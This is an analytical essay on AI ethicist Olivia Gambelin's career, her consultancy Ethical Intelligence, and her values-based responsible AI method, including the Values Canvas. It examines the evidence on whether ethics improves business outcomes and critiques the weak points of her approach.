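# Olivia Gambelin's values-based approach to responsible AI

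## Gambelin's career and her idea of the AI ethicist

Olivia Gambelin is an American AI ethicist, consultant and author. She advises companies on how to build, buy and use artificial intelligence in line with values they have chosen and defined, such as privacy or fairness. In 2019 she co-founded Ethical Intelligence, a consultancy on the ethics of technology, and in 2024 she published the book *Responsible AI: Implement an Ethical Approach in Your Organization*. AI ethics has grown fast, but Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, finds its boundaries unclear and the expertise it requires poorly described. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, ask who counts as an AI ethicist. Much of Gambelin's answer comes from her own career.

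### From physics to a consultancy

Gambelin grew up in Silicon Valley and worked in technology start-ups there, mostly in digital marketing. She began university studying physics. She told Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast *Pondering AI*, that she liked the theory, so an adviser suggested a course in logic, and she moved to philosophy. Baylor University's *Not 'Can we?,' but 'Should we?'* lists her degree as a 2017 BA in philosophy and entrepreneurship.

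She then moved to Brussels to work as a privacy researcher for a consultancy, at the time of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. *Probability & moral responsibility with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2020), an episode of Ben Byford's podcast *Machine Ethics*, covers this period. Speakers at one conference after another called for "ethics". When she asked what they meant, they told her that management handled it, but she never found the managers responsible. She returned to university for a master's in philosophy at the University of Edinburgh, with a concentration in AI ethics.

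Her thesis was about blame and self-driving cars. When such a car kills a pedestrian, people feel that somebody must be held responsible, but it is unclear whether to blame the company, the programmer or the car. Technical people often told her that the problem would fade as cars improved and crashes became very rare. Gambelin called this the "probability intuition" and argued the opposite, that the blame for each crash rises as crashes become rarer. She reasoned that people go easier on an offender whose record and background made the crime likely than on someone with a clean record and no motive, of whom they expected better. In the same way, they forgive an experimental car more readily than a nearly perfect one. The analogy is shaky, since courts commonly punish repeat offenders more harshly, and the argument describes how people assign blame rather than how they should. Gambelin herself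 said that she had only scratched the surface. Still, she was right on the practical point that a lower crash rate does not settle who is responsible for the crashes that remain.

At Edinburgh she also co-founded the Beneficial AI Society, a weekly pub meeting of programmers, philosophers, lawyers and social researchers. One night they argued over where the value of personal data comes from. The scientists said it came from the pooled dataset and the work of drawing conclusions from it, while the philosophers said it lay in the individual record. The argument went unresolved, but Gambelin thought it mattered in practice, because a programmer who considers a single record worthless will be careless with it. Companies became interested in the group. Kelly (2019), in *New Edinburgh Consultancy Looks to Shake Up AI Ethics*, quotes her as seeing both demand and supply, "but there's nobody in the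 middle".

### What Ethical Intelligence sells

Gambelin and Anna van Oosterzee, a fellow Edinburgh graduate, launched the firm in August 2019 with a team of 15 specialists. The University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy graduates launch tech ethics consultancy* lists the Scottish Government and the investment firm Franklin Templeton among its first clients. An early product was a charter on the ethical use of data for a childhood obesity project involving the Scottish Government and Unicef.

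The firm markets its work as "Ethics-as-a-Service", a name modelled on "software as a service". In *Ethics as a Service*, the first issue of the firm's magazine, Ward, Roome and colleagues describe a service that offers ethical advice and decision-making at scale, through tools that adapt to the client's context. They promise less harm from unexamined technology and new avenues of growth. They insist that the tools need trained ethicists to work, and the firm has mainly sold access to people, though the name suggests automation.

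The clearest example is the EI Ethics Board, which the firm launched in 2022. Gambelin describes it in 4TU.Ethics' *Interview with Olivia Gambelin, CEO of Ethical Intelligence* (2023). Experts apply to join a network, which then had 79 members, mostly academics and independent consultants. The firm interviews applicants once to check that they have the skills they list and again to test how they solve problems. It wants people who are curious and slow to judge, because clients are often afraid of the subject, and it also looks for bravery. For each client, the firm studies the technology, industry and country, then picks three experts, usually one with a background in management, one in hard technology and one from the client's industry. The client talks to its board through an online platform and can call on the rest of the network when a new problem comes up.

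Early clients included large organisations, but the firm soon turned to start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, which can rarely afford an ethics team. An undated marketplace listing, Proven's *Ethical Intelligence*, prices the board at $6,000, discounted to $4,800. It also offers start-ups help with AI that will "increase sales and reduce costs", which is much closer to ordinary technology consulting.

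When Byford and Gambelin (2024) spoke again in *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin*, Gambelin said that generative AI had shifted demand from designing systems to adopting them. Much of her upcoming work, she said, was for companies in sensitive markets that felt they had to use AI and could not risk a public failure. Her firm, Ethical Intelligence, now presents itself as a professional community. Crypto News Navigator's company listing, *Ethical Intelligence*, repeats the firm's description of a network where practitioners share experience and best practices. The claim to be the "world's largest network" of such practitioners is the firm's own. In October 2025 the journalist Jacob Ward (2025), in *Can AI Be Ethical?*, introduced Gambelin as an adviser to AI companies in Silicon Valley and to regulators in Brussels. It is unclear how much consulting Ethical Intelligence itself,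 as distinct from its founder, still does in 2026.

Alongside her work at the firm, Gambelin has served on the founding editorial board of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer Nature journal, and on the advisory board of the Ethical AI Governance Group, according to the biography published by Kogan Page, her publisher. It also says she has co-chaired a committee on criteria for AI experts at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Analytics India Magazine adds that she has served on an external ethics committee at Save the Children US. She also co-founded Women Shaping the Future of Responsible AI. Most of her public argument reaches people through podcasts and *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, which Reletter lists as a free Substack newsletter by Gambelin and Karin Golde.

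### Why the ethicist must be brave

*Brave* (Gambelin, 2020) offers a preliminary definition of the AI ethicist. It appeared in October 2020 in the journal on whose editorial board Gambelin sits. She asks what an ethicist is in the context of AI, then what responsibilities industry adds, and ends with the characteristic she thinks underlies the whole role.

Connor Wright begins *Brave* (2021), his summary of the essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, by arguing that AI ethics does not belong to ethicists alone. A lawyer may spot a treacherous definition, and a member of the public may see how a system would affect daily life. With self-driving cars, the ethicist can comment on the trolley problem (the thought experiment about whom a runaway vehicle should hit), but engineers have to know how to turn any answer into code, and older people can explain what they need the cars for.

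The ethicist's task is to work out from moral principles what is right and wrong in a particular case, and to apply the result to a concrete product. The ethicist must know the industry and how the system works well, but doesn't need to know every ethical theory. Gambelin does not want the ethicist to write code. In Analytics India Magazine's *You Got To Have A Strong Backbone To Be In This Career*, she said that coding distracts from why a project exists, and that an ethicist can ask good questions just by knowing, for example, how supervised and unsupervised learning differ. She also said that being a decent person does not qualify someone for the work, because a decision built into an AI system is repeated for everyone the system affects.

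In industry, the ethicist also faces commercial pressure. Colleagues may stay silent when profits are at stake, and the ethicist may be the only person in the room ready to veto a lucrative product. Others will look to the ethicist to say who is responsible for a fault, which requires objectivity and some understanding of decisions that were not logical. Wright gives the example of IBM's facial recognition, which the company released despite problems with bias. Finding out whether the team lacked information or was under pressure to ship is more useful than asking why anyone would release a harmful product. Gambelin opens most client meetings by telling people that they are not bad people, because a person who feels accused stops listening.

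She concludes that ethicists need bravery, because one who blocks a launch can become the scapegoat for it. The law does not always protect them, since a product can be legal and still deserve to be stopped. For example, a company might keep raw data private in a country whose law requires it but expose the same kind of data elsewhere. Kainos' *Responsibility is not only a role* quotes her on speaking up: "you are aware that your points may jeopardise such an enormous profit". Fellow ethicists had told her that courage was a common theme in their work. In the magazine interview, she reasons that even the best protocol and the most complete ethics charter achieve nothing if their author stays silent in the boardroom.

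That shows that courage is necessary, but not that it comes first, because the same reasoning applies to authority. An ethicist who speaks up also achieves nothing if nobody has to listen. This is probably the more common failure. Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019) describes "ethics owners" in technology firms who must answer outside criticism while serving the company's internal processes and profits. The pressure to fit in makes them less able to object, and a moral victory can look like a punishment. Will Griffin, chief ethics officer of the AI company Hypergiant, says in the Kainos report that these people know their subject but lack the backing to change their own companies' products.

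Speaking up can even make matters worse. *AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (2022) describes a dilemma in which the better an ethicist communicates a problem, the lower the chance of fixing it. Its example is Timnit Gebru, who tried to change Google from within, co-wrote an article on the dangers of large language models, and then seemingly lost her job over it. She had courage but lacked protection, and she went on to found an independent research institute. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* emphasizes institutional measures: a confidential way to raise concerns, ethics training for every employee, and principled leadership. It treats appointing an ethics manager as not a bad idea, but not enough without these measures.

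Gambelin conceded part of this in the magazine interview, saying that technology companies, unlike hospitals, have not settled where an ethicist fits, who holds the power to decide, or whether leaders will back the role. Wright suggests spreading several ethicists through a company so that no one objects alone. Gambelin's closest reply is the way she set up her business. She told Byford that an outside consultant is neutral because the consultant wants neither a promotion nor a bigger budget from the client. The EI Ethics Board also requires the client's leaders to meet its experts monthly or quarterly, partly to prevent ethics washing, which is publicly professing ethical commitments that change nothing. These arrangements secure a hearing and remove the fear of a stalled career, but they do not give anyone the power to stop a product, and a consultant still has to worry that the client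 may not renew the contract.

### Responsible AI without ethics

Gambelin treats the AI ethicist's work as one part of responsible AI, her umbrella term for developing and using AI well, which also covers regulation, governance and safety. In William Blair's *Can AI Be Ethical*, an interview from before her book came out, she described AI ethics as a design practice in which the ethicist looks at the technology and asks which values it should protect or promote.

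Gambelin concluded from this, when she discussed the terms with Byford in 2024, that a company can do responsible AI "without ever touching ethics". She pointed out that AI can go wrong without hurting anybody outside the firm, for example by disrupting a team's work or wasting money. Preventing that is good business practice, and every company that uses AI needs it. Ethics begins when a company engages with particular principles and human values, such as fairness, transparency, empathy and curiosity, and not every company will. The distinction also helps Gambelin when a client meeting gets stuck on a moral dilemma. She can set the dilemma aside, put the ordinary business foundations in place, and return to it once the company is able to act on an answer.

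Her definition is not entirely consistent. In the same conversation she described responsible AI as making AI that does not mess up "parts of society and humanity", and a company can hardly judge whether it has met that standard without asking ethical questions. Her claim works if "responsible AI" means only sound operations, but if the term also covers avoiding harm to other people, it involves some ethics.

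Byford told her that he sees it the other way around, with AI ethics as the whole. He recalled that people in the field first called themselves AI ethicists, and he suspected that "responsible AI" caught on because companies dislike the word ethics. Gambelin agreed that they always do. She had told William Blair that her split is commonly accepted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* uses the wider sense of ethics, which includes what people should do with AI systems, what risks the systems involve and how to control them.

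The choice of words affects who is in charge. In Gambelin's usage, the strategy belongs to whoever owns AI in the company, often a chief AI officer or head of technology, and ethics is an optional speciality. Byford puts the ethical question before the rest, including whether to build the system at all. Gambelin's version gets more companies started, but it also lets a company call itself responsible because its operations are well run, when customers will probably assume the label means more than that.

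AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Within that field, alignment means making a system's behaviour fit human intentions or values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses value alignment together with the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Gambelin usually uses "alignment" to mean the fit between a product or a company and the values the company has stated. She agreed with Nevala's summary of her position, that ethics is about people using their values to direct how they develop and use technology, not about putting values into the machine. Either kind of alignment can exist without the other. A company might follow its own definition of privacy in every product decision while the model inside the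 product behaves in ways nobody intended. A company that has never written down its values might also have a model that does exactly what its developers want.

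## How her method turns values into decisions

A company has to choose its values and write down what they mean before it can check a product against them. Gambelin's *Responsible AI* (2024) starts with that task and ends with a strategy for the whole organisation. The first four of its 14 chapters define ethics in AI and explain how to find and define values, apply them to risk and innovation, and fit them to the company's objectives. Chapter 5 gives five reasons not to invest in responsible AI and one reason to do so. Chapter 6 presents the Values Canvas, a tool for finding blind spots, and the next three chapters work through its three parts: people, process and technology. The remaining chapters help a company assess its progress, build its strategy and decide who is responsible for what.

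Gambelin told Byford that she wrote the book for business leaders who feel they have to adopt AI and want to do it well from the outset. People kept asking her where to start and what they were missing. She expects specialists in responsible AI to find a well-organised account of what they already know. Early readers seem to agree. In NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, one reader with over 20 years in digital work thought it better suited to beginners, and another expected a book for practitioners and found one for executives. Kogan Page's *Responsible AI*, the publisher's page for the book, lists case studies from IKEA, Nvidia, Rolls-Royce and NatWest.

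### Choosing and defining values

In Pondering AI's *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*, Gambelin puts values on the same level as business objectives because they shape a company's mission, its brand and people's trust in it. Choosing values settles little by itself, though, because companies differ mostly in how they define them. Nevala guessed that companies' published lists overlap by 75 to 90 percent, and Gambelin was ready to recite the usual entries from memory.

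Her example of a bad definition is "privacy: we don't steal your data". She estimates that a line like this covers perhaps 5% of the cases a company will meet. As a rough test, she suggests that a line you would proudly shout from a rooftop is probably not a definition. A good definition is detailed enough to give employees some help in different situations.

Gambelin wants a company to write down its definitions and then revise them, for example when a team runs into a case that a definition doesn't cover or finds that following it has bad effects. She calls this kind of learning "moral maturity". She often meets clients who never start because they fear they have to get ethics completely right at the first attempt. If they expect to revise a definition, they can begin with an imperfect one.

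Larger companies should also write their definitions in layers. Each business unit adapts a company-wide root definition to its own work, and each product team adapts it again, with every layer referring back to the root. Suppose a company defines privacy as customers knowing what it holds about them and being able to limit how it uses that information. For the sales department, this might become a rule about which customer records staff may paste into a chatbot. Engineering might need a rule about who can see the logs. The fitness app team might have to decide how long to keep location data, which the payroll software team would not. Rules like these are specific enough for an engineer to act on, while most corporate value statements are not.

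Her method is weak in one respect, which is that a company can revise a definition for bad reasons as well as good ones. If a profitable feature violates the privacy definition, the team can drop the feature or decide that the definition "needs fine tuning". Bate and Lloyd worry about this kind of drift in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, but they don't recommend freezing values either. They want organisations to stay responsible as their values shift. Gambelin's root definition gives some protection, since a product team can't quietly rewrite it. Companies would be better protected if they also recorded the reason for each change and had someone outside the product team approve it.

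### Testing the definitions

The next step is to test the chosen values and their definitions inside and outside the company. A simple internal test is to ask several people how a value works in practice. Gambelin says she has often done this with teams who assured her they took responsible AI seriously, and everyone gave a different answer.

Outside the company, testing means talking to the people the system is for. In the William Blair interview, she gives the example of a start-up making software for nurse practitioners. Its developers may assume they know what the profession needs because they are designing the product, and forget to ask any nurses. She thinks companies commonly lack this kind of feedback loop, and regards the gap as a failure of democracy inside the firm.

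Feedback also has to arrive early enough to change the design. Gambelin argues that Facebook had no good way to use research on the Like button's effects to revise it, and that by the time Instagram experimented with hiding likes, the feature was too entrenched to remove easily. Her point about timing is reasonable, but she supported it with a bad statistic. She said she thought suicide rates had doubled or tripled in the year after the button's release and that people had traced the rise to it. But the overall rate in the United States rose only slightly that year.

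### Risk and innovation

Once a company has a tested definition of a value, it can use that definition to manage risk, by asking how to prevent violations of the value, and to innovate, by asking how to design something that advances it. With privacy, a team working on risk looks for ways that user data could leak, while a team working on innovation might ask whether a new feature could give users a better kind of privacy than they are used to.

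Her banking-app example shows more clearly how protecting a value differs from increasing it. The value is human agency, here meaning customers' control over their money and information. A team trying to protect it will restrict where information can go within the app and how the bank shares it. This is useful, but it gives customers no more control than they had before. If the team instead asks how the app could increase their control, it might build a system of nudges that customers set for themselves. Customers could discuss their finances with it as they would with an adviser, and the data would stay locked within their own system.

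The example is a sketch, and Gambelin reports no results from a real bank. But it shows why she objects to treating ethics purely as a list of prohibitions, because restricting access to data would not have led the team to the adviser. Nudges steer people, so a tool like this increases customers' agency only if they choose the goals themselves. It could reduce their agency if the bank sets the defaults and earns money when customers take out loans.

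Designing for values is older than Gambelin's book. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes value sensitive design as a framework for bringing human values into the whole design process, and cites a 2022 work that Gambelin wrote with Steven Umbrello. Her current research extends the innovation side of her approach. Developers often try to give an AI system a human quality such as curiosity, and she thinks the result is shallow. A recommender that suggests random subjects only seems curious, whereas a curious person can also tolerate uncertainty and wants to know more. She would rather ask what kind of system would make its users curious, but says she doesn't have the answer yet.

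The book includes a framework for deciding, for each value, whether to spend more time and money on managing risk or on using the value to compete. The choice also depends on the industry. Gambelin finds that companies in finance, health and media usually come to her with questions about risk and compliance, while companies in creative or lightly regulated fields ask how to turn a value into a competitive edge.

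Even so, she encourages most clients to start with risk. She compares a company without safeguards to a leaking water tank, which you have to plug before it is worth filling. A team that thinks only about innovation may miss a new regulation, and its members will keep wondering whether they should be building the product. With safeguards in place, they can stop worrying and be more inventive.

This is sensible advice for a bank, but Nevala warned that programmes focused only on risk turn into checklists. Risk work also never finishes, since every new model and law brings more of it, so a company that waits until it has dealt with all its risks will never reach the innovation side. Gambelin's answer is to talk about innovation from the start, so that people see the safeguards as the dishes they wash before they watch television. It would be safer to give the innovation work a budget and a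 date as well.

### The Values Canvas

The Values Canvas is Gambelin's tool for finding out why nobody at a company uses its definitions, even when they are excellent. She modelled it on the Business Model Canvas, a standard one-page planning template for entrepreneurs. That template lists nine areas to consider when starting a company, so that founders can see what they have and what they lack. Gambelin noticed that companies new to responsible AI, like founders, didn't know where to start or what they were missing. Her canvas also has nine boxes, which she calls elements, in three groups of three.

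The comparison is imperfect because poor fairness practices can go unnoticed. A founder who fills in the Business Model Canvas badly will find out when customers don't pay, but the people a company treats unfairly are often applicants it turned away, so it may not hear from them.

The people pillar concerns who is building or using the AI. Its three elements are educate, motivate and communicate. "Educate" covers whether employees have been trained in the company's values and know what those values mean in its own context. "Motivate" covers whether they have a reason to apply them. Staff with crammed schedules will ignore a cumbersome framework, so Gambelin wants performance targets to reflect the values. "Communicate" covers whether people are talking to each other about the work. She has seen one team spend six months looking for a solution that another team in the same company had been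 using for a year.

The process pillar covers how the company builds or uses AI. Kogan Page's *The Three Pillars of Responsible AI*, an edited extract from the book, places AI governance under this pillar. Even trained and willing employees need workflows that leave room for ethical questions, policies that set out what the company expects, and checkpoints where somebody makes the decision. Without these, one team's good decision doesn't carry over to other teams.

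The technology pillar covers the AI a company builds or uses. According to the extract, the company has to check that its AI and data practices match its values, keep up with new techniques in responsible AI, and have suitable tools. It must also hold the systems it buys to the same standard as the ones it builds, since it will have to answer for the consequences either way. This is difficult when the company rents a large model from a developer, because it can't inspect the training data or change how the developer trained the model. It can ask questions, run tests, limit what staff use the model for, or choose another supplier.

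A company fills in the canvas by writing down what it already does under each element. The empty boxes show where to spend next quarter's budget. According to the *Values Canvas* download page, companies can also use it to document existing ethics work, and they can focus on one element or plan all nine together.

One activity can fill several boxes. Gambelin's example is a company's quarterly workshop on fairness. The training covers "educate", and a reward for employees who find new ways to reduce bias covers "motivate". Participants spend half of each session describing their recent work, which covers "communicate".

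The canvas can also miss conflicting incentives. An engineer might win the prize for reducing bias in March and still have a bonus that depends on launching in April. The "motivate" box would be filled, but the engineer would have a stronger incentive to launch on time than to reduce bias. A filled box shows that a practice exists, and the company has to check separately whether it works.

### Small firms, large firms and who is in charge

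Small firms would fill in the canvas with fewer activities, each covering several elements. A start-up with 20 employees could make good progress by running the quarterly workshop and adding a question about values to the product review it already holds. Gambelin thinks that small firms can change faster because it is much easier to train 20 people than 20,000, though they have difficulty finding the money.

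Large firms are more likely to need a separate solution for each element, such as a yearly course for engineers, new performance targets and a channel for sharing solutions between departments. They also tend to put their frameworks into governance software, because they can't rely on everyone knowing each other. How teams already work matters too. If they are used to making their own decisions, a rigid approval process imposed from above will cause friction until people stop using it. Sometimes the best solution is an extra step in a tool that staff already have.

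One chapter of the book covers the phases of responsible AI adoption and how a company can tell which one it is in. Gambelin told Byford that a mature company balances the two sides, having guarded against the obvious mistakes and begun to design for its values. By that standard, a bank with no interest in designing for its values is not mature, even if it has a large compliance department.

Gambelin puts the company's head of AI in charge of the responsible AI strategy, because she treats it and the AI strategy as one. Everyone else has a part too, and the book sets out roles for communications staff, product managers, quality assurance and executives. She describes the whole effort as change management. Putting one person in charge of both strategies gives responsible AI a budget and a say in decisions. But that person's career probably depends on getting AI into use, and they also have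 to decide when to hold it back. Banks usually separate those two jobs, and a company following Gambelin's method would benefit from giving someone else the power to object.

### When values conflict

A company can use the canvas to discover that it has no training on fairness, but the canvas is much less help when two well-defined values conflict. For example, a lender that wants to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, but its definition of privacy may rule out collecting that information. The lender could fill in all nine boxes of the canvas and still not know whether to collect it.

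Parts of the method help when values conflict. Good design can sometimes remove the conflict, as in the banking app, where the adviser needs a lot of personal data but keeps it within the customer's own system. Living definitions also let a company record how it resolved a hard case, so the next team can build on that work. But Gambelin doesn't give a general rule in either podcast for deciding which value should give way. *Values at Play*, a design method that its creators applied to games, doesn't rank values either, but it makes the search for conflicts a separate step. Designers check each component of the product for conflicts between values and work through them while building prototypes. Gambelin could add a similar step without changing much else in her method.

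In Gambelin's method, the company chooses whose values count. That is fine for some purposes. At an event held by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, one speaker gave the example of an AI system that answers employees' questions from the firm's own records, where the firm's values and code of conduct clearly apply. The choice is harder for public products because, as the political scientist Andy Hall said there, "different people want different things."

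Byford asked Gambelin whether a company could build its strategy on values that are bad for society. She said it could, but that this is "far less likely" if the company has chosen its values deliberately, defined them, and tested them inside and outside the company. She thinks it is a worse mistake to say "we're good people" and never ask which values are driving the work. When a company chooses badly, she would say the values weren't strategically right for its product, its market or the society it serves.

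Gambelin is probably right that testing helps, since a company that asks outsiders will hear about problems its own staff would miss. How much it helps depends on whom the company asks and whether it has to act on their answers. Customers are easier to find than people rejected by a hiring system, and the company has more reason to please them. The company also decides what to do with the answers, so testing can inform the public about a choice or give them some influence over it, but it doesn't give them a vote. The method also depends on good faith. Gambelin says she isn't writing for people with ill intentions and that catching them is a job for regulators and non-profits.

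### Does any of this change decisions?

In one of the better-known experiments on the subject, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill found in 2018 that telling people to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, had no observable effect on their decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical decision to make. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

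Gambelin could fairly say that the experiment supports her method. A general code that people read once is close to what she calls a proclamation, and her method adds training, incentives and definitions written for a particular team. But the failure of the simple approach, in a setting where nobody's job was at stake, doesn't show that her more elaborate one works.

Researchers have started to study tools closer to hers. The *Data Ethics Canvas*, from the Open Data Institute, is a set of questions for any project that uses data. It covers a single project, while the Values Canvas covers the whole organisation, and it includes a direct question about whether the team is building in the ideas of people the project affects. In *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl looked back at how organisations have used it. Such research can show how a canvas fits into people's work, but finding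 out whether it leads to better products would take a comparison with similar teams that didn't use it. In *Digital Ethics Canvas*, Hardebolle, Macko and colleagues (2023) developed a similar tool for assessing and reducing the ethical risks of digital technology.

There appears to be no independent evaluation of the Values Canvas itself, and the support for it comes from Gambelin and people who like it. Geoff Schaefer, head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, praises it on the publisher's page as unusually practical. The post list of Gambelin's newsletter, *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, includes one case study and one piece on use cases, from August and September 2024. When Nevala asked about results, Gambelin described product ideas she had never seen elsewhere and clients who told her they had fallen in love with their technology again. These stories are encouraging,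 but Gambelin sells the method and had no reason to collect cases where a company filled in the canvas and changed nothing.

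## Whether ethics helps business, and what law must do

Gambelin tells companies that ethics will improve their products and their business, and rarely asks them to make sacrifices for it. In *Ethics and Business*, an alumni interview for her old high school, she said that the main risk of leaving ethics out of design is that "you're cutting yourself short". A company that believes her has a reason to adopt her method even if it has little interest in ethics, so it matters a lot whether she is right.

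### Why she thinks values pay

Gambelin's best argument is that values can generate product ideas. A value gives a design team something to aim for, whereas prohibitions only rule options out. In her example, this approach led to a banking app with a financial adviser, which no rule about data sharing would have suggested. Competitors are also subject to the same laws, so a company can't stand out by obeying them, but it might stand out by offering unusually good privacy. An economist could object that companies would already be selling ethical products if they made money, but Gambelin can answer that most companies have never looked for such opportunities.

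Some researchers want the field to move closer to Gambelin's approach. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026) argues that responsible AI will not spread if researchers only criticise harmful systems and never offer companies something they can deploy. It calls for work that pursues ethical principles and business value together. However, it is a position paper and does not measure how such products sell.

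Gambelin also argues that accountability earns trust. She told Pondering AI that technology companies have long used disclaimers to push responsibility onto their users. A company that states a responsible AI policy takes some of that responsibility back, because people can hold it to what it wrote. In her experience, the companies that do this are coping better with the upheavals in the AI market, and their customers are loyal.

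Gambelin told a story she had heard about a vendor that lost a software sale by refusing to share its responsible AI policy. The buyers liked the vendor and had reached the end of their procurement process when they asked for the policy. The vendor replied that it was proprietary. The buyers went to another supplier because they couldn't see why an honest company would hide such a thing.

The story is second-hand and Gambelin named neither company, but it is plausible. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It reports that leading firms now include responsible AI criteria in procurement, and that work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Still, the vendor in the story lost the sale for withholding a document, so a vendor with a well-written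 policy that nobody followed might have won it.

In March 2024 Gambelin told investors on the podcast of William Blair, an investment firm, that "you can hold ethics and success in the same hand." She argued that responsible AI makes projects less likely to fail, so a company takes a bigger risk by neglecting it than by paying for it. Ethics then helps the company become a leader in its field, she said. She also wants someone among the decision-makers to judge success by long-term impact, since most of them already focus on short-term revenue growth.

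### The evidence on returns

She told those investors that MIT and the consultancy BCG had found that companies practising responsible AI reduce their rate of AI failures by 28%, when the usual failure rate is between 86% and 93%. If the reduction is relative, a company whose AI projects used to fail 90% of the time would still see about 65% of them fail. That improvement would be worth having, but the figure doesn't show that responsible AI caused it. Companies with responsible AI programmes are probably richer and better managed than those without, and good management would help their AI projects anyway.

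Newer consultancy surveys have the same problem. EY, which sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 975 executives in 21 countries for its 2025 Responsible AI Pulse survey. Companies that monitored their AI in real time and had an oversight committee were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. But the executives were describing their own companies, and these practices weren't randomly assigned, so the survey can't show that they caused the improvements.

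Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, mention similar surveys by Bain and IBM, in which companies that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. But they call the business case "weak at best". They compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one. A company that pays for safety teams and testing can't charge more for the result if a careless rival uses the same marketing language.

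Openness doesn't necessarily solve this. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, opposing lawyers and competitors a list of them, while a rival that says little avoids that disadvantage. The opposite happened in the vendor story, and both probably happen. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification as the remedy, so they have a reason to describe the market as broken, but the difficulty they describe is real.

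Investors seem to share Gambelin's belief but lack the expertise to act on it. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* reports that three out of four institutional investors in a survey launched in February 2025 were concerned about systemic AI risks in the funds they back. These figures measure only opinion. Investors who can't recognise good practice are unlikely to pay more for it.

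Academic research is more independent but hardly addresses returns. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal how people work, but they are a poor way to measure profit. No study appears to have tracked similar companies over time and compared the earnings of those that adopt responsible AI with those that don't.

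The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. In AI Data Analytics Network's *CEO Olivia Gambelin's Interview About Her Journey and Insights in Responsible AI*, Gambelin says that some clients saved time on governance and that one avoided a lawsuit by catching a fault in its data early. Ethics can evidently help a business, but whether it usually does is unknown.

### When values cost money

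*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) is the best-known account of what happens when ethics isn't obviously profitable. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks and workshops. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice.

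The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they had trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because leaders set those dates to beat investors' expectations. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

The same intern worked at a company that made its money from engagement, the time and attention users give a product. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. This is a serious difficulty for Gambelin's argument, because if ethics must be shown to be profitable before managers approve it, the ethicist has to prove the value of preventing a scandal that never happened, while the cost of a late launch is obvious to everyone.

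Some of the interviewees had already adopted her approach. One rarely used the word "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make something better, which everyone could support. But several others described a case where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature. It is hard to present that to the team building the feature as an improvement to it.

Conditions have since improved in some ways. Deng and colleagues describe companies setting up oversight committees, making checklists mandatory and using fairness tools that few practitioners had heard of before 2022. Yet more than 120 of their 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint continues into 2025. Start-ups have more trouble than large companies because they are trying to survive. Gambelin is right that 20 people are easier to train than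 20,000, but a start-up's staff may have no time for training. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so this assessment comes partly from inside the industry.

A business case also protects a value only while that value is profitable. The review finds that practitioners often appeal to long-term profit when they ask leaders for support, and that several studies warn against relying on this argument. Companies may adopt the practices that suit their incentives, publicise them, and skip the rest. Their priorities also change. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

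Gambelin's method handles conflicts between ethics and profit better than her sales pitch does. She puts values on the same level as business objectives, and a company that took this seriously would sometimes accept a loss for the sake of a value, just as it might accept lower profits to enter a new market. But she also told Pondering AI that people light up when they realise that "this isn't a trade-off". Executives who have heard only that will be badly prepared the first time a value conflicts with profit.

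### Facebook and the long run

Gambelin's reply to much of this is that unethical design makes money only for a while. When Byford asked about interfaces that manipulate people, Gambelin said the approach works in the short term, but then people tire of it. Her example was Facebook, which she said had designed its product to keep users on the screen. She said that among the youngest generations, "No one uses Facebook anymore."

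She was right about the direction. That same month, December 2024, the Pew Research Center reported that 32% of American teenagers used Facebook, down from 71% a decade earlier. But the share using Instagram, which is also owned by Facebook's parent company, Meta, had risen from 52% to 61%. By September 2025, Meta counted more than 3.5 billion people using at least one of its apps daily. Many teenagers had moved to other apps that compete just as hard for their attention, which looks more like a change of fashion than a rejection of manipulation.

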